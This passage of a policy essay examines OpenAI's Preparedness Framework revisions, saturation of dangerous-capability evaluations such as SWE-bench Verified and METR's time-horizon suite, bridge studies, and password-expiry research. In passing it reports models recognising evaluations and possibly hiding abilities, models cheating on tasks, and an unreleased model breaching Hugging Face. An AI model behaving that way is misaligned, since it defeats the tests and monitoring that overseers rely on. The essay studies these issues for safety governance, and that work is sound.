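| Tests during training | At every doubling of effective compute | When OpenAI's forecasts justify them | No | Lower |
| Outside audits of test results | Promised | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | No | Lower |
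| Critical level in cybersecurity | Exploits across all software projects | Exploits in many hardened critical systems | No | Higher |
| Models that act against their developer's wishes | One sentence | Safeguards for large-scale internal use at High cyber capability | In general terms | Higher |

OpenAI was open about the categories it dropped. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which was the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would instead handle the risk through a ban on using its products for political campaigning, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models for this risk before release. Investigations can catch propaganda campaigns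 that are already running, but they are a poor substitute for knowing beforehand what a model can do.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing and pointed to the company's earlier definition of Critical persuasion, the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He has a good case at the Critical level, since a model that persuasive would very likely threaten severe harm. The old category also included tests for deception and social engineering, which now appear only under research categories.

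OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a year later in May 2026, brought back harmful manipulation, listing it beside loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said the document explained how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice, while the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Legal requirements may have led OpenAI to restore a category that critics had failed to persuade it to keep.

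OpenAI had a better reason for moving nuclear threats. It said that it could not fully study weapons development outside a classified setting, so it had little prospect of running a good test. It moved self-replication because it did not think its account of how the harm would happen was mature enough. But under the 2023 text, a model that could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction counted as Critical, and OpenAI could not have continued developing it without strong safeguards. In the new text, OpenAI suggests only that it might start tracking the ability again.

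### Losing the Medium level

OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, saying that they had played no part in its operations. Yet it had previously been allowed to release a model only if the model scored Medium or below. Before releasing a model, OpenAI's leadership must now judge, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Under the old rule, OpenAI measured risk after safeguards by rerunning its dangerous-capability evaluations on the protected model. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on these evaluations even if a determined user can get around the refusals. OpenAI called this approach flawed and replaced it with reports that examine each safeguard separately. The new approach is probably better for finding weaknesses, but outsiders can no longer compare a score with a limit.

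The change also made it harder for readers to compare results from different models. In his essay, Mowshowitz argued that the four levels had given people a scale on which to place models, even if nobody expected a new model to score Low. By contrast, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better. It praised the more sensible structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. But it also called the text underspecified and not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

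### The changes OpenAI did not list

OpenAI narrowed its rule on fine-tuning without saying so in the log. Under the 2025 text, testing should reflect the access attackers are likely to have, with fine-tuning given as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release. Fine-tuning is no longer explicitly required for models that stay on the company's servers. In the log, OpenAI wrote only that the framework gives more detail on how it draws out a model's abilities.

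One argument for this rule is that a user who cannot fine-tune a model cannot exploit abilities that only fine-tuning reveals. But a thief who steals the weights can fine-tune the model, and the framework elsewhere requires security against theft. OpenAI kept a partial substitute by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. This keeps refusals from obstructing the tests, but it does not train the model in the dangerous subject.

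OpenAI also removed the fixed trigger for tests during training. Elsewhere in the document, it explained that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before, which makes computing power a worse warning sign. But the 2023 rule had also required tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough, so it already covered some of these cases. Under the new rule, OpenAI tests models before release, and it chooses a checkpoint to test during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk.

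OpenAI replaced its promise of outside audits with a statement that it would work with outside testers if it thought a release warranted deeper testing and if such testing was available and feasible. It kept regular third-party audits of its security controls, but those do not show whether it measured a model's abilities correctly. Neither the framework nor the announcement that accompanied it, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives a reason for dropping the wider promise. If OpenAI had kept that promise, the resulting audits might have provided the first direct evidence of how formal audit affects a frontier developer's tests.

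In 2025, the Critical thresholds for biology and AI research became harder to reach, while the cybersecurity threshold became easier to reach. The log covers the general meaning of High and Critical but not the changes to each definition. In biology, a model had counted as Critical if it could help anyone at all create a known threat. It now must be able to either help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole production process without people. In AI research, a model had counted as Critical if it could do research fully autonomously, for instance by finding a way to halve the computing power needed. It now has to be a superhuman research scientist or speed up progress fivefold for several months.

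This revision is hard to reconcile with the idea that scrutiny lets frameworks grow but not shrink. OpenAI removed some protections openly and others without listing them, and called the result a set of targeted improvements. The size of the revision may have made the unlisted removals harder to notice. The change to fine-tuning is not among the twelve items in the log, so a reader could find it only by comparing the two documents line by line.

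### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The best-known addition allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

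OpenAI argues that its safeguards can achieve less once a rival has released a model without comparable ones. If anyone can already get the same help with an attack from an unprotected model, blocking that help on ChatGPT prevents little harm. The conditions make the clause more transparent than a quiet change of policy.

These conditions are less restrictive than they look. The worse the rival behaves, the easier it is to argue that OpenAI adds little to the risk. If the rival has no safeguards at all, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. And if several developers reason this way, each can correctly call its own contribution small while together they make dangerous help much easier to find.

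Another passage lets rivals' conduct influence decisions with fewer conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the passage does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. Outsiders who wait for OpenAI to invoke the rival-release clause could therefore miss a release that the same reasoning affected.

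### A dispute over the wording

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model at that level widely inside its own systems. In its critics' view, OpenAI weakened this requirement with the release, although it did not edit the framework's text.

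Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI acknowledged its measures might not appear to meet this standard. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body existed to settle the disagreement before release.

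The framework's wording gives OpenAI limited support. It mentions long-range autonomy when describing the danger, but not as a condition in the list of required safeguards. Once the dispute had begun, any clarification would have been awkward, because stricter wording would have suggested that OpenAI had broken its rule and looser wording would have looked like a retreat. This may be the best example of ossification in OpenAI's history, although there is no public evidence that anyone at the company proposed a clarification and then dropped it.

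### The August 2026 announcement

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and on 18 August the company said the framework needed to change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), said more cautiously that the company would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that extended beyond it.

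The framework's basic design dates from 2023, but OpenAI revised many of its thresholds in April 2025, including the one that Astra met. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* formally placed the model at Critical, following the 2025 wording, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. The earlier wording required exploits across all software projects, so OpenAI might have argued that Astra fell short. But both versions also count a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal, so Astra might still have met the earlier threshold.

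The larger problem was that the framework focused on release, while the new dangers were appearing during training and testing. OpenAI had not monitored all the training runs and tests in which models used tools. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

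OpenAI introduced all this before publishing a new version of the framework, so the outdated text had not prevented staff from adopting better procedures. But an auditor who checked only whether OpenAI followed its framework would not have recorded the improvement, and would not notice if the company later abandoned it.

### Ossification or neglect

Most of the evidence suggests that OpenAI lacked rules on monitoring and containment because of neglect. Scrutiny does not explain the delay, since OpenAI had shown in 2025 that it could defend a long list of changes, several of them unpopular. The missing rules were also additions, so the expected loss from a hostile reading (p × L in the developer's inequality) was already small.

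OpenAI also had plenty of warning. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. The company was already planning as if each new model might reach High. In April 2025, it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had left the safeguards for that level unspecified until then, so the procedure was unfinished more than obsolete.

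OpenAI said the new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the model involved had not been monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. This suggests that OpenAI underestimated the benefit of new rules, B in the inequality, until the incident.

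A shortage of staff to maintain the framework could have contributed to the delay. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. Even if the report is right, the team was disbanded too late to explain most of the delay.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December 2026. It released Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the revision and without the expected update in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. The 2025 text also requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and described those controls in blog posts. An auditor would have to decide whether blog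 posts count as specifying a standard.

OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, suggests what a new version might contain. It describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to public release. The company also said that frontier training should take place without live internet access. These practices cover the stages that the framework had neglected, but until OpenAI adds them to the framework, readers cannot tell which ones are commitments.

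### Limits that move with the evidence

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that several developers share a cap on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, in a post by Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, says the cap would change as confidence in safety improved and human capabilities grew. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model.

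This would build revision into the rule, so a change would not have to look like a broken promise. It would also address the problem behind the rival-release clause, because a cautious developer would fall less far behind if its competitors had to meet the same standard. But each developer would need the others' agreement to change the standard, which could slow even obvious corrections. The planned changes also seem to be mainly increases in the limits as confidence grows. Without a stated standard of evidence, developers could loosen the limits simply because they had become more confident.

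OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, adds that the proposal does not settle how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do. It also reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

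### What public trackers catch

Outsiders can compare versions of the framework only if someone keeps the old ones. AGORA, an online archive, has a copy of the December 2023 version. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, runs Watchtower, a public dashboard that records changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them.

Gallagher's account of Watchtower's findings shows the value of checking companies' conduct as well as the wording of their frameworks, because it includes two problems that comparing the texts would not have revealed. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Google upgraded a version of Gemini, and the new model more than doubled its predecessor's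 score on a reasoning test, but Google at first pointed to safety evaluations of the earlier model.

Gallagher argues that companies will converge on the weakest rules if they write their own, and all the cases she chose support that view. Watchtower also depends largely on what companies publish. It can reveal a missing report or a score above a stated limit, but not how carefully staff ran a test or whether a safeguard works.

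Risks are also easy to lose track of when they move from one document to another. OpenAI moved part of its response to persuasion risks into the Model Spec, which it reorganized around five values in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Someone who followed only the Preparedness Framework would have missed that revision.

Trackers that record edits and violations are also bad at detecting ossification. A developer that revises its framework gets an entry and perhaps some criticism, while one that leaves an obsolete test in place may get neither. This gives developers a reason not to revise. Trackers could reduce this imbalance by also recording when each developer last reviewed each threshold. OpenAI promised in April 2025 to review its framework at least once a year, so a tracker's maintainers could have asked for the result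 in April 2026, four months before the company announced that the framework had to change.

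## Dangerous-capability evaluations that outlive their usefulness

A capability threshold is only useful if an evaluation can show whether a model has reached it, and evaluations go out of date much faster than the wording of a framework. A developer may keep running an obsolete evaluation because it fears how outsiders would interpret a change, as the ossification argument predicts. But it may also do so to save money, out of habit, or to compare its new model with earlier ones.

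### How an evaluation ages

An evaluation is saturated when models score so high that testers can no longer use it to distinguish between them or rule out danger. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that testers need some tasks a model can do and some it can't to set lower and upper bounds on its ability. Once a model can do nearly all the tasks, testers lose the upper bound. This is a particular problem for dangerous-capability evaluations because, as Anthropic found in biology, they are better at ruling out a danger than at proving one.

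Models can saturate an evaluation well before they reach 100 percent. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its changes to the code pass a set of automatic tests. The best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had often failed and found serious faults in at least 82 of them. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score about 84 percent, so there was little real progress left to measure.

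Some of the faulty tests accepted only a function with a particular name, which the problem description never gave. In another case, the description mentioned one bug but the tests covered three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. The problems and their solutions are public, so models may be trained on them. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could recall details of some problems or the original fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed knowledge of the release notes for the software it was repairing. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, faulty questions would make a model look safer than it is and leaked answers would make it look more dangerous, so a score affected by both might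 not look unusual.

Results also become outdated as testers get better at eliciting a model's capabilities. They depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. METR (2026) reran the same tasks on the same models with a different scaffold. The length of task that o3 could complete half the time fell from 94 minutes to 78, while for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 122 to 164. Only o3's drop was statistically significant. A developer that keeps an old scaffold so that its results stay comparable may underestimate newer models that work better with other tools.

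Models may also recognize when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A model that recognizes a test might hide an ability or behave better than usual. European carmakers tuned their vehicles to a known laboratory test, but a model could learn to recognize tests from its training data without anyone intending it. This kind of ageing is the hardest to notice because the scores may stay the same.

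### Evaluations that developers kept

The clearest case of a developer running evaluations it considered uninformative is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on its tests of the model. The card says the model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated evaluations for AI research, so they no longer helped to rule out dangerous autonomy. Anthropic reported the scores for completeness but expected to discontinue the tests. The model had also solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic said its existing cybersecurity tests could no longer track progress.

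Anthropic therefore based its decision about AI research mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 respondents thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The survey was probably more informative than the saturated tests, since the respondents used the model for the work in question. But it was much harder for outsiders to check, and the respondents were judging their own employer's model.

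Anthropic says it still reports these evaluations for completeness, which could cover both habit and a wish to keep results comparable. Readers of earlier system cards expect the same rows of numbers, and the old scores show roughly when each test stopped working. Continuing to report them does little harm as long as the developer says they no longer affect the decision.

The effort of replacing an old evaluation is a stronger reason to keep it when no replacement exists yet. METR's task suite shows how much work building one can take. Testers need to know how long each task takes a skilled person, but by January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that evaluating one model with an existing suite takes at least one to two weeks, because the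 software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check whether the model cheated.

Neither Anthropic's system card nor OpenAI's notice about SWE-bench Verified cites an actual or expected audit as a reason for keeping or dropping a test. This is only weak evidence that outside review played no part, since a company would be unlikely to admit keeping a useless test to satisfy reviewers. No developer has yet faced a statutory audit.

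These motives should eventually lead to different behaviour. If cost is the main obstacle, a developer will drop an old test once it has a cheap replacement. If it cares most about comparability, it will run the old and new tests together for a while. If it fears reviewers, it will keep the old test in the documents they check long after its staff have stopped relying on it. The AI research tests for Opus 4.6 slightly resemble this last pattern, but Anthropic announced that it expected to drop them, which a company worried about reviewers would be less likely to do. A developer might also choose a new test because it is easy to defend. That motive is easier to see in the history of password rules.

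Testers can choose their tasks more freely when they aren't checking compliance, as METR's work on a later model shows. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days before its release, using five tasks that included a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly and a task about the quality of conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, and said it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in the company's policies. It could therefore choose whatever tasks seemed most useful. An auditor checking a threshold would have to use the evaluation in the framework or argue that a different one measured the same thing.

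### Evaluations that developers withdrew

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and keeping the 500 that seemed sound. On 23 February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the set and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI describes tracking the abilities this benchmark measures as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, so it had been using the scores for more than publicity.

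OpenAI made the withdrawal easy to defend. At least six engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 problems, another team checked any fault they reported, and OpenAI published examples of both the faulty tests and the leaks. In the developer's inequality, this work raised J and lowered p. L was probably small too, because no score would have required OpenAI to stop work. A company would find it harder to withdraw a biology test if its latest model had just exceeded the test's threshold, even with equally good evidence of faults.

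OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer and milder leaks there, but in July it withdrew its support for that benchmark too.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, still has a page describing *SWE-bench Verified* but marks the benchmark "Flawed". Adding a warning like this takes little effort and lets an organization keep a series of results without encouraging people to rely on it. A developer could label a saturated evaluation in a system card in the same way.

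Epoch instead corrected FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. It published a second version in June 2026 after addressing errors in 42 percent of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43, so percentage scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. By September Epoch considered that tier saturated. The correction extended the test's useful life by only about three months, but it was still worthwhile because it gave a more accurate record of how quickly models had caught up.

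METR has responded to saturation by adding harder tasks and some that a computer can't score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is its latest update, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its own researchers graded the designs and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these may stay informative for longer than programming problems with automatic tests. But an auditor would find the results harder to reproduce, because other researchers might grade the same designs differently.

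### Why a small change can break a trend

Replacing a test means losing the ability to compare new results with old ones. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American schoolchildren, ran into this problem in 1986. Average reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to have fallen in two years by more than specialists thought plausible. The people running the assessment had changed the order and timing of the questions, and how they combined reading questions with other subjects in the test booklets, without intending to make the test harder.

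To find out whether these changes were responsible, they ran an experiment in 1988, randomly assigning pupils to take either the 1984 or the 1986 version of the test. Any large difference between the groups therefore had to come from the procedure. In *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990), Beaton and Zwick concluded that the changes accounted for much of the apparent decline, and advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

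Taken literally, that advice would mean never changing a test. NAEP instead runs two assessments. The long-term trend assessment keeps its questions and procedures largely the same, so officials can compare pupils with those of earlier decades. The main assessment changes as schools and subjects change. When officials modernized the trend assessment in 2004, they gave the old and new versions to separate groups of pupils in the same year, so they could tell whether a difference in scores came from the test or the pupils.

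Running a frozen school test alongside an updated one costs more, since somebody has to pay for both, and the frozen test gradually matches less of what schools teach. The arrangement suits AI less well because a frozen AI evaluation can saturate within a year or two, whereas a reading test stays usable for decades. A developer could run an old evaluation alongside a new one for a few models, but after that the old one would add little information.

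### How a bridge study works

A bridge study for AI has an advantage over the NAEP experiment because the same model can take both tests without remembering the first. The testers first choose models with a wide range of abilities, including some close to any threshold that depends on the results. They run the old and new tests on every model under the same conditions. If they have changed both the tasks and the software, they also run the old tasks on the new software to separate the effects of the two changes.

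The testers then compare each model's results on the old and new tests. If every result has shifted by about the same proportion, they can use a single factor to convert old scores and the threshold to the new scale. If the shifts differ, they can give only a range. They should report both sets of results until readers can follow the trend across the change, and then retire the old test.

METR revised its measure of time horizon in January 2026. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 of the 155 tasks it kept, mostly because instructions were confusing, models could cheat, or the scoring contained errors. It replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute had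 developed.

METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out others partly because they were no longer publicly available or would have needed major changes to their scaffolds. To compare old and new results, testers therefore need to run the old models on the new tasks while those models still work. METR did this for two models just before their developers withdrew them.

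The estimated time horizon rose by 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 29 percent for o3 and 55 percent for GPT-5, but fell by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs, and a smaller part to the software.

Suppose a developer had set a threshold of 300 minutes (5 hours) on the old suite and wanted the equivalent on the new one. Converting with Opus 4.5's results would give about 332 minutes, while converting with GPT-5's would give about 465. The developer should probably give Opus 4.5 more weight, since its horizon was much closer to 300 minutes, but the conversion would then depend on a single model. A sceptical reader would have good reason to ask why the new threshold wasn't lower than 332.

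### Claude Opus 4.5 and a five-hour threshold

A developer could also keep the same threshold and change the test. A threshold in hours is only partly hypothetical, because Anthropic's early benchmark for autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The table shows how Opus 4.5 would have compared with a fixed threshold of 300 minutes as METR changed its method. The last row uses the correction of 3 March 2026, which METR (2026) says lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

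| Method | Estimate for Opus 4.5 (minutes) | Above 300 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, old software | 289 | No |
| Old tasks, new software | 270 | No |
| New tasks, new software | 320 | Yes |
| New tasks and software, after the correction | 256 to 320 | Only if the correction was under 6.25 percent |

Under a framework that tightened safeguards at 300 minutes, the model would have moved from 11 minutes below the threshold to 20 minutes above it, and might then have dropped below it again because METR fixed a mistake in its calculations. The framework would have required stronger protection in January and perhaps not in March, even though the model had not changed.

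A threshold of 4 hours would have given the same answer every time, since all the estimates are above it, and so would a threshold of 6 hours. Changing the method affects the decision only when a model is close to the threshold, which is also when the developer has the most to gain from choosing a convenient method. It therefore helps if an outside body such as METR does the measuring, or if the developer commits to the new test before it knows how its next model will score.

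A bigger weakness of the fixed threshold is that it ignores uncertainty. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old suite and 170 to 729 minutes on the new one. Both intervals include the 300-minute threshold, so METR's data could not show with confidence whether the model was above or below it.

A framework could instead require stronger safeguards unless testers can rule out a horizon above the threshold. With a threshold of 300 minutes, Opus 4.5 would have needed the safeguards on either suite, because the upper end of both ranges is far higher. With a threshold of 900 minutes, only the new suite would have ruled out a longer horizon. This better suite would have raised the best estimate of the model's ability and still justified weaker safeguards, because it reduced the uncertainty. A reader who saw only that the developer had changed its test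 and then relaxed its safeguards would probably call this loosening.

The change of suite also altered the apparent speed of AI progress. For models released since 2023, the doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, called the faster estimate the most relevant news in the update. METR was more cautious. It thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measured slightly different trends. The new doubling time lay within the old confidence interval, but METR considered this a weak check because the suites shared many tasks, so their results should have agreed more closely than those of two independent samples.

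### What happens near the limit of a test

The correction in March shows how saturation makes results depend on the analysis. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 5 hours and β is 1, the model has a one-in-three chance of completing a 10-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 1 hour 15 minutes.

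METR had mistakenly penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50 percent line at a longer task length, so METR had overstated their horizons. With enough tasks that a model fails, the data would determine where its curve crosses the line. But the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the crossing point for the strongest models depended more on the shape of the curve.

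METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours. It then changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, but its 50 percent horizon was only 9 hours, because the real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and raised the estimate. The hypothetical model's 80 percent horizon, however, nearly doubled to over 2 hours. A developer could therefore make the model look more or less capable by choosing which of the two horizons to use.

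The choice of tasks mattered too. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspected that a few optimization tasks, at which this model was especially good, were having a large effect. Leaked tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Lee points out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was already very wide, from 5 to 66 hours.

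METR doubled its supply of long tasks in January but called the new suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report (METR, 2026). In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A framework that named this suite would have needed another revision within months of adopting it. If each revision took the developer a year to justify, the framework would never have contained a working version of the test.

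### Thresholds based on the rate of progress

Developers can avoid some of these problems by basing a threshold on how fast models improve. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would have moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that lengthens every task time by the same proportion raises all the horizons together without changing the growth rate. A new set of tasks can still change the growth rate, as METR's did, because it may raise the results of strong models and lower those of weak ones.

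Anthropic's threshold for AI research already depends on a rate, because it is set at AI doubling the pace of progress. METR's finding that this pace had roughly doubled at the company drew on benchmark scores, which grew at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR included recent internal models. Both best estimates were below 2, and METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. These figures alone therefore don't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and outsiders who could test only public models would have put the company further below it.

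METR measured this pace with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. Such an index works a little like a permanent bridge study, because testers can retire a saturated benchmark and add a harder one as long as enough models have taken both to link the scores. But an index of general ability is a poor substitute for a test of a specific danger, because it could show that a model is more capable than its predecessor without showing whether a novice could use it to make a weapon.

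### A trial that aged before publication

The most direct way to answer that question is to test what novices can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 participants. They worked on laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps of building a virus from genetic material, some using language models and others only the internet. About 5 percent of the group with models and nearly 7 percent of the group without them completed the whole sequence, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but this may have been due to chance.

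Unlike a question set, this design measures what people accomplish in a laboratory, and participants can't pass by recalling a leaked answer. Randomization makes it unlikely that one group did better because its members were more skilled. But so few people finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that same month. METR estimated its time horizon to be about six times as long as that of o3, which came out in April 2025. Those estimates concern software and provide little evidence about laboratory work, but they show how much models could change between the start of a trial and its publication. The result is still good evidence about the models in the trial, but it can't rule out that a 2026 model would help novices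 more.

Repeating the same trial would produce a more current result, but the internet that the comparison group uses will have changed. If search engines include more answers from AI, that group will get some of the help that the trial is meant to measure. The difference between the groups could then shrink even as both became more capable. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the new internet group with the old one as well as with the group using models.

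A bridge study could make such expensive trials useful for longer. Researchers would run quick evaluations on the same models that participants use in the laboratory and see how the two kinds of result relate. The trial would still be reasonable evidence about a later model that scored about the same on the quick evaluations, but developers would need a new trial for one that scored much higher. This would work only until models saturated the quick evaluations, and researchers would need trials of several models before they could trust the relationship.

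Developers and auditors could also state in advance when a result expires. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators report what would make their results obsolete, and whether and when they will repeat the tests. Their examples of what could make a result obsolete are substantial further training, changes to the system around a model, and changes in how people use it. These criteria concern the model, so a developer would need to add others for the test itself, such as a score above which the test no longer counts as evidence of safety. Replacing the test would then follow the published procedure, and the developer would have less to explain.

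## Password expiry and the choice of methods an auditor will accept

Outside assessors have checked companies' password rules for years, so these rules can show how formal audits affect a procedure. AI evaluations cannot yet show this. Many organizations make staff change their passwords on a fixed schedule, often every 90 days, to shut out any intruder who has stolen a password without being noticed. Administrators had been doing this for more than 25 years before researchers measured how well it worked.

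### Guessing the next password

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, reported what they believed was the first such measurement. Their employer, the University of North Carolina, made users change passwords every three months and stopped them from reusing an old one for a year. It gave the researchers 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, with at least four consecutive passwords from each. They unscrambled as many as they could with cracking tools. That left 7,752 accounts for which they knew one password and could try to guess a later one.

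The researchers then simulated an intruder who knows an old password and wants a newer one. Their program made small edits to the old password, such as changing a 1 to a 2, capitalizing a letter or moving the digits to the front. It tried up to three edits in a row from a list of 534. The researchers used four-fifths of the accounts to train the program to choose which edits to try first, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

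An intruder with unlimited guesses, such as one attacking a stolen encrypted file, would have found the newer password for 41 percent of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. Login pages usually lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but trying a shorter list of 50 single edits still broke 17 percent of accounts, and successful attacks took fewer than five guesses on average. The full program succeeded 63 percent of the time against users who had already edited an old password to make a new one.

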